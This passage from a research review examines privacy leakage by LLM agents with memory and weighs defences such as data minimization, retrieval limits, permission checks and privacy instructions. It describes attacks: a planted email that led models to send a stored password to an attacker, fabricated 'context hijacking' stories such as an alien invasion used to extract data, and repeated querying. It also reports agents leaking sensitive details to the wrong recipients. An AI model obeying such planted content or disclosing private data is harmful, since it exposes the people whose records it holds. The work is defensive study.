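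The average success rate over many attacks understates the danger, because a real attacker can try several methods and keep the best one. In a separate demonstration, the researchers connected the same two models to Google's email and file storage and planted one malicious email. The models sent a stored password to the attacker in 198 of 200 attempts.

### Separating amount from everything else

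None of these studies can show how much the effect of the amount of data depends on the model, the channel or the attacker. Huang and colleagues come closest, because they vary the store, the retrieval depth, the search rule, the channel and the model. But they mostly change the amount under one set of conditions at a time. In the memory tests that varied the amount, every query leaked everything it retrieved, so the any-leak rate started at 100% and could not rise as the memory grew.

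A better experiment would combine the factors. It could draw on one large collection to build stores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 records, each containing all the records in the smaller ones. It would test every model on each store at the same retrieval depths and through the same channels. The results would show directly whether doubling the depth raises leakage for one model but not for another. The models should include some with moderate leak rates, because the amount of data can have little effect on models that always leak or never leak.

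The experiment would also have to separate the effect of private data from the effect of context length. One version could add private records to the context, and another could add the same amount of text that contains no private data. If both changed leakage equally, length would be the likelier explanation. The user's task should stay the same in both versions, unlike in *CI-Work*.

Identical queries may not test every data store fairly, because a query that names a particular document is useless against a store that doesn't contain it. Adapting the attack to each store avoids this problem, but the attacker's skill may then vary with the amount of data. The experiment should therefore include both a fixed and an adaptive attack, use the same number of queries for every store, and continue after the first leak. Ordinary requests without an attacker would provide a baseline.

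The researchers would need to record which items the system retrieved, which entered the context and which reached an outsider. They could then tell whether a larger store changed the search results or the model's behavior. If they put the same few marked records in every store, they could also see whether a particular patient's record becomes less likely to leak as other people's records are added.

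Such an experiment would need about 290 independent trials in each of the two conditions to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the any-leak rate from 20% to 30% at the 5% significance level. With 20 trials per condition, the difference would have to be about 40 percentage points to have the same chance of being detected. Trials that share a store are not fully independent, because one unusual selection of records can affect every query. Each store size would therefore need several random selections of records, not just more queries to the same store.

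## Does giving an agent less data reduce leakage?

Giving an agent less private data generally reduces leakage, but it often makes the agent less useful. The best results so far come from withholding the data that a particular task doesn't need. Less selective cuts tend to remove useful items along with sensitive ones.

A developer can restrict data at several points between the private store and the output. The table lists the main options.

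| Restriction | What it should lower | What it may cost |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller store | The leaked count, though the leaked share of the store may rise | Facts that a later task needs |
| Fewer items per query | Exposure and the leaked count | Useful items that rank too low in the search |
| A filter that passes only what the task needs | Exposure, the leaked count and the any-leak rate | Useful items that the filter wrongly removes |
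| Separate memory for each user | Leaks from one user to another | Knowledge that users could have shared |
| Permission checks before retrieval | Leaks to people without permission | Facts that a recipient needs but has no recorded right to see |

### A smaller store

The earlier experiment on a health-records agent suggests that deleting records at random is an inefficient way to reduce leakage. Cutting the memory from 500 records to 50 would prevent only about half of the leaks, and each remaining record would be about five times as likely to leak.

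Owners can also choose what the agent stores. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested this as part of a benchmark for memory systems, the software that stores and retrieves what an agent remembers. They wrote 96 one-sentence facts in 12 categories, and 12 user policies that each banned one category, such as health. A language model screened every fact under every policy before storage.

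The screen blocked 81 of the 96 banned facts, so at most 15 could still be retrieved. Without it, the system stored and retrieved all 96. But the screen also blocked 164 of the 1,056 permitted facts, which made up two-thirds of everything it blocked. It blocked facts about government IDs in 62 of the 88 cases where the user had banned something else, and health facts in 44 of 88. Whether a fact was blocked seems to have depended on how sensitive it looked as well as on what the user had asked for.

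Removing data later is harder. Goel and colleagues tested five systems on 100 requests to forget a fact the agent had known. The best system complied with 47, the next best with 19, and the other three with none. Some of these failures come from how the researchers connected the systems to the benchmark, because they left out one product's own deletion function. Even the best system only hides a deleted memory from the agent's search and keeps the original in a log, so someone who obtains the log can still read it.

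### Fewer items per query

Retrieving fewer items per query directly reduces exposure. In the health-records experiment, cutting retrieval from five records per query to two reduced the number of leaked items by more than half. How much this hurts the agent's performance depends on whether the search can identify the relevant items.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, compared giving an assistant all the user's memories with giving it only those above a certain similarity to the user's question. With all the memories in context, those from an unrelated part of the user's life influenced the reply in 56.2% of the cases designed to test for leakage. With the similarity cutoff, this fell to 24.4%. But the assistant also failed to make good use of helpful memories in 71.3% of the cases that called for them, up from 23.3%.

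This is a looser kind of leakage than telling a landlord about a biopsy, because the reply may go only to the user. But the loss of usefulness probably carries over to other settings, because similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, and a useful fact can be about something else. For example, a question about where to eat on Friday may not closely resemble a note about a peanut allergy, but the assistant needs the note to answer well.

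### Passing on only what the task needs

Bagdasaryan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Air Gap*, proposed an early design for filtering by task, called AirGapAgent. It uses two language models. Suppose a user asks the agent to book a table at a restaurant. The first model, the minimizer, receives the task and all the user's data, and selects what the booking requires, such as a name and phone number. The second model talks to the restaurant and receives only that selection:

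$$U_{\min} = M(t, U)$$

Here $U$ is the user's data, $t$ is the task and $M$ is the minimizer. The restaurant's messages never reach the minimizer, so they cannot influence the selection. If the restaurant has a good reason to ask for something else, the agent can ask the user for permission to share it.

AirGapAgent is designed to stop an attack called context hijacking, in which the other party invents circumstances that would make sharing seem appropriate. In one example, the restaurant says that aliens are invading and that it needs the user's data to save Earth. An agent that holds all the data has to recognize every such story as false to avoid a leak, while AirGapAgent can't reveal data it was never given, even if the story fools it.

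Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the design on eight tasks with 20 invented people, each described by 26 facts. The other party asked for one fact at a time. The table shows results for the 20 facts and six tasks where it was clearest what the agent should share.

| Model | Private facts withheld under attack, ordinary agent | Same, AirGapAgent | Suitable facts shared without an attack, ordinary agent | Same, AirGapAgent |
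|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 45% | 97% | 99% | 89% |
| Gemini Pro | 38% | 92% | 74% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 87% | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral Large | 35% | 91% | 87% | 83% |

Without an attack, the ordinary Gemini Ultra agent withheld 94% of private facts, so the filter helped much more when there was an attacker. All four models are now old. Gemini Ultra also labelled which facts were suitable to share, and this favors the agents built on it.

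The filter needs a clear description of the task. When it was given only the general area, such as "healthcare", the share of private facts withheld fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even without an attack. For movie recommendations, the share fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. A standing instruction such as "handle my email" would presumably give a filter just as little information.

When the minimizer removes a fact, it also protects against repeated attempts, because the agent cannot reveal the fact however often an attacker asks. An agent that has the fact in its context and withholds it 95% of the time will more likely than not reveal it within 14 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested only one question per conversation, so they did not measure this advantage, but it follows from the design.

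Even with a filter, the number of leaked items grows with the size of the store. On the full set of facts and tasks, the minimizer kept out about 90% of the private facts. At that rate, it would let through two of 20 unsuitable facts and 200 of 2,000 unsuitable emails. It would also have to read the whole mailbox for every task. Searching first and then filtering the results would take less computation.

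### Seven kinds of memory, 729 messages

Goel and colleagues tested this arrangement in another part of their benchmark. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 500 emails and 229 chat messages, each for a particular recipient and purpose. The synthetic material for these tasks contained 2,110 details suitable to share and 1,914 that were not.

The researchers compared an agent without memory, an agent with everything in its context, and agents using four memory systems, including their own, MilaMem. They also ran MilaMem with a language model filter that checked each retrieved memory and passed on sensitive information only if the task clearly needed it.

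| Setup | Unsuitable details leaked | Messages with a leak | Suitable details included | Helpful messages | Helpful messages without a leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 1.2% | 2.9% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
| Everything in context | 50.8% | 69.0% | 96.5% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Mem0 | 50.2% | 68.9% | 84.6% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| Letta | 45.5% | 62.3% | 78.3% | 76.3% | 23.2% |
| HippoRAG | 53.3% | 71.7% | 96.1% | 94.8% | 26.8% |
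| MilaMem | 35.3% | 57.6% | 63.1% | 74.9% | 30.9% |
| MilaMem with filter | 16.7% | 31.8% | 57.5% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

The agent without memory wrote more messages that were both helpful and free of leaks than the agent with everything in context. The few leaks from the agent without memory may be guesses, details mentioned in the request itself, or errors by the model that graded the messages.

Using a memory system by itself did little for privacy. The systems could return up to ten items per query, and an average task came with only 5.5 labelled details, so the limit probably excluded little. MilaMem leaked less than the others, perhaps because it also dropped any match that scored less than half as high as the best one. But compared with having everything in context, it reduced leaked details by 30% and suitable details by 35%, so its search apparently did not distinguish between the two.

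Adding the filter to MilaMem reduced leaked details by 53% and suitable details by only 9%. The filtered system also did better on every measure of leakage than having everything in context. The average number of details leaked per message fell from 1.3 to 0.4, and the share of messages with a leak fell from 69% to 32%.

Whether the filter is worth using depends on how bad a leak is compared with an unhelpful message. Suppose an unhelpful message costs one unit and a message with a leak costs $c$ units. The average costs per message are then

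$$\text{everything in context: } 0.05 + 0.69c$$

$$\text{filtered memory: } 0.30 + 0.32c$$

$$\text{no memory: } 0.66 + 0.03c$$

Of these three options, the filtered memory is best only when $c$ is between about 0.7 and 1.25. If a leak is more than 1.25 times as bad as an unhelpful message, the agent should have no memory. Most people would put $c$ well above 1.25 for a letter that reveals a biopsy result to a landlord.

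This calculation overstates the risk of memory in ordinary use, because every task in the test included at least one unsuitable detail, while many everyday requests don't bring anything sensitive into the context. The results also come from a single run of each setup, and the researchers did not check the grading model, GPT-4o mini, against human judgments.

The filter's value also varied with the kind of message. In the 69 tasks involving friends, the filtered agent still leaked in 54% of messages. Only 25% of its messages were both helpful and free of leaks, compared with 30% for the agent without memory.

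### Secrets attached to useful facts

The filter in HEAMS accepts or rejects whole entries, but a private detail often appears in the same sentence as information the agent needs. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) studied this in 265 workplace scenarios. In one, an agent has to schedule a meeting, and an employee's note mentions a cancer treatment on Tuesday at ten. The agent needs to know that the employee is busy then, but not why.

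The researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol all the information in a scenario and told it to prioritize privacy. It passed on 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task, 35.7% of private details attached to useful facts, and 42.9% of details that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Removing unrelated private data would therefore have prevented very little accidental leakage in this test. Removing it could still help against an attacker, who may ask for that data.

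Rewriting an entry can work better than removing it. In tasks that involved assigning work to software developers, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 18.0% of unsuitable details. When the researchers also supplied each useful fact without its private detail, this fell to 4.9%, and the agent completed more tasks correctly. Labeling the details as sensitive reduced the rate only to 16.5%. In a real system, however, a person or program would first have to write the cleaned version, which requires the judgment that the agent lacks.

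Two newer filters in the style of AirGapAgent, Privasis and PrivacyChecker, check or clean a model's output instead of restricting its input. In Gupta and colleagues' tests, each reduced the share of unsuitable details passed on from 24.8% to about 6%. But the share of necessary information that the agent gathered fell from 97% to 75% with Privasis and 78% with PrivacyChecker, so filtering still made the agent considerably less useful two years after AirGapAgent.

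### Separate memory for each user

Gupta and colleagues also compared private and shared memory in a team where each employee has an agent, and a coordinator passes messages between them. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Memory | Restricted details that reached the wrong user's agent or memory | Unsuitable details passed on | Necessary information gathered | Messages between agents |
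|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 16.1% | 58.9% | 12.7 |
| Private to each agent | 10.1% | 13.7% | 54.3% | 12.3 |
| Shared by all agents | 34.8% | 12.4% | 66.4% | 5.7 |

Shared memory made the agents more useful and more than halved the number of messages they sent each other. It also slightly reduced the share of unsuitable details they passed on while working. However, it made more than three times as many restricted details available to the wrong users. Measuring only what the agents passed on would therefore have made shared memory look safer.

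The first column mostly measures exposure. A detail counts as soon as it enters a memory that the wrong user's agent can read, even if that user never sees it. Over months of use, however, each new request gives an agent another chance to repeat the detail.

Running the same task repeatedly also exposed more leaks. Averaged over eight models and three system designs, the agents passed on 19.7% of unsuitable details in a typical run, but 27.4% in at least one of three runs. If every detail had been equally likely to leak in each run, three runs would have exposed about 48%. Many details must therefore have leaked in more than one run, but a single run still missed a substantial part of what the system could leak.

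Splitting records across separate memories helps against an attacker if access to one memory does not give access to the others. Suppose a hospital divides its 500 records equally among ten wards, and each ward's memory behaves like the 50-record memory in the earlier experiment. An attacker who can send 30 queries to one ward's memory would get about 31 records, compared with 59 from a single memory holding all 500. An attacker who can send 30 queries to every ward's memory would get about 310.

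Separate memories also don't protect users from attacks on their own agents, such as those by the malicious tools described earlier.

### Checking who is present

A permission check can exclude an item before the model sees it. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, describes a rule for assistants that take part in several conversations. The system records who was present when it learned each fact. It may later use the fact only if everyone in the current conversation was present then:

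$$V \subseteq A$$

Here $V$ is the set of people who can see the current conversation, and $A$ is the set who were present when the system recorded the fact. If Bob tells the assistant something in a private chat, the assistant can't use it in a group that includes Alice, because Alice was not there. But it can use something from the group chat when it talks to Bob alone. If the system isn't sure who is present, it uses only public facts.

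In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. This confirms that the software applied the rule correctly, but it isn't evidence about how models behave, because the check runs before any model is involved. Working without a model also makes the check more consistent than a model-based filter, which can make a different decision each time an attacker asks.

However, the rule withholds too much. If Alice learned Bob's news from someone else, the assistant still can't mention it to her. Liu accepts this because working out who already knows what would require the kind of guesswork the rule avoids. The system also can't separately check each fact in a summary that combines several conversations, so it withholds these summaries from everyone except the owner.

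The letter about late rent shows why permission is not the same as relevance. If the assistant is in a conversation with the landlord, the rule excludes the hospital's message about the biopsy, but also the employer's message about the delayed salary, which is the explanation the landlord needs. If the owner drafts the letter alone with the assistant, the rule allows both messages, so the biopsy can still end up in the letter. Liu's guarantee covers what enters the context, not what the agent does with it.

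A permission check also fails when an attacker acts with the permissions of a legitimate user, as in the Copilot attack described earlier.

### Leaving the data in place

Telling the agent to be careful is easier than restricting its data. *CI-Work* tried two kinds of instruction with GPT-5 in its office tasks. One was to withhold sensitive information. The other was to consider the roles of the sender and recipient, and whether each piece of information was appropriate to share.

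| Instruction | Sensitive entries leaked | Tasks with a leak | Necessary entries passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| Withhold sensitive information | 9.0% | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Consider roles and appropriateness | 9.0% | 22.1% | 84.9% |

With either instruction, more than a fifth of tasks still had a leak. The general instruction prevented leaks in 6.5% of tasks, but the share of necessary information that remained also fell by about 12 percentage points. The more specific instruction gave almost the same protection and removed less of the necessary information.

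Users can easily undo such gains. When the user listed relevant sources for the agent without checking them for sensitive content, the share of tasks with a leak nearly doubled from its original level. The agent also passed on less of the necessary information.

Privacy instructions had a larger effect in Gupta and colleagues' team scenarios. In the system with a coordinator, the strictest instruction reduced the share of unsuitable details passed on to 17.6%, from 45.6% with no instruction. But it also reduced the share of necessary information the agents gathered, from 87.5% to 55.4%.

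The arrangement of the data matters too. Hannoon and colleagues kept the memories the same but grouped them under headings such as health, finance and employment, instead of giving the model one long list. In the best version, a language model could add new headings when needed, and the leakage rate fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points across seven models. Failures to use helpful memories also fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. Grouping reduced leakage much less than the similarity cutoff did, but with no apparent loss of usefulness.

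The test cases contained at most about 16 memories, so the benefit could be different with hundreds. Grouping also leaves every memory in the context, where an attacker can still ask for it.

### Could extra data hide the private data?

The leaked share often falls as the amount of data grows, so an owner might add harmless material instead of removing private data. Decoy records in the store could take up places in the search results, and padding in the context could draw the model's attention away from the secrets.

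Decoys could work against a weak attacker. Suppose a store holds 200 private records and an attacker sends 30 queries that each retrieve four records at random. The attacker would reach about 91 of them by the earlier formula, and adding 1,800 decoys would reduce this to about 12. Both the number and the share of private records reached would fall, unlike in the memory experiments, where the added records were private too.

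But an attacker who sends 300 queries instead of 30 would again reach about 90 private records. Extra queries take almost no effort to write, as the attack by Lyu and colleagues showed, so the decoys would have little value unless the system also limited queries. The decoys would also have to resemble the private records closely enough to compete with them in a search, so they would get in the way of the owner's searches too. The system could remove them from the owner's results only if it could tell the owner from the attacker, in which case it could refuse the attacker.

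The best evidence for padding is the dilution effect in *CI-Work*, but that effect came with leaks in more of the tasks and a loss of necessary information. The added entries included sensitive ones, so padding with only harmless entries might lead to leaks in fewer tasks, though it would not obviously help preserve necessary information.

How well padding works also depends on the model. Longer contexts made it harder for an attacker to extract a Social Security number from Claude Opus 4.6, but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Padding can also cause a model to overlook the instructions that protect the data, which may have happened with the reminders in Phan and colleagues' tests.

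Even if padding reliably halved the chance of a leak, repeated attempts would shrink the benefit. If padding cut the chance that a secret leaks from 10% to 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one leak in 20 independent attempts would fall only from 88% to 64%. Removing the secret from the context would reduce that chance to zero.

In the health-records experiment, each patient in the larger memory was safer only because the attacker took other patients' records instead. The falling share is therefore not a reason to keep more private data either.
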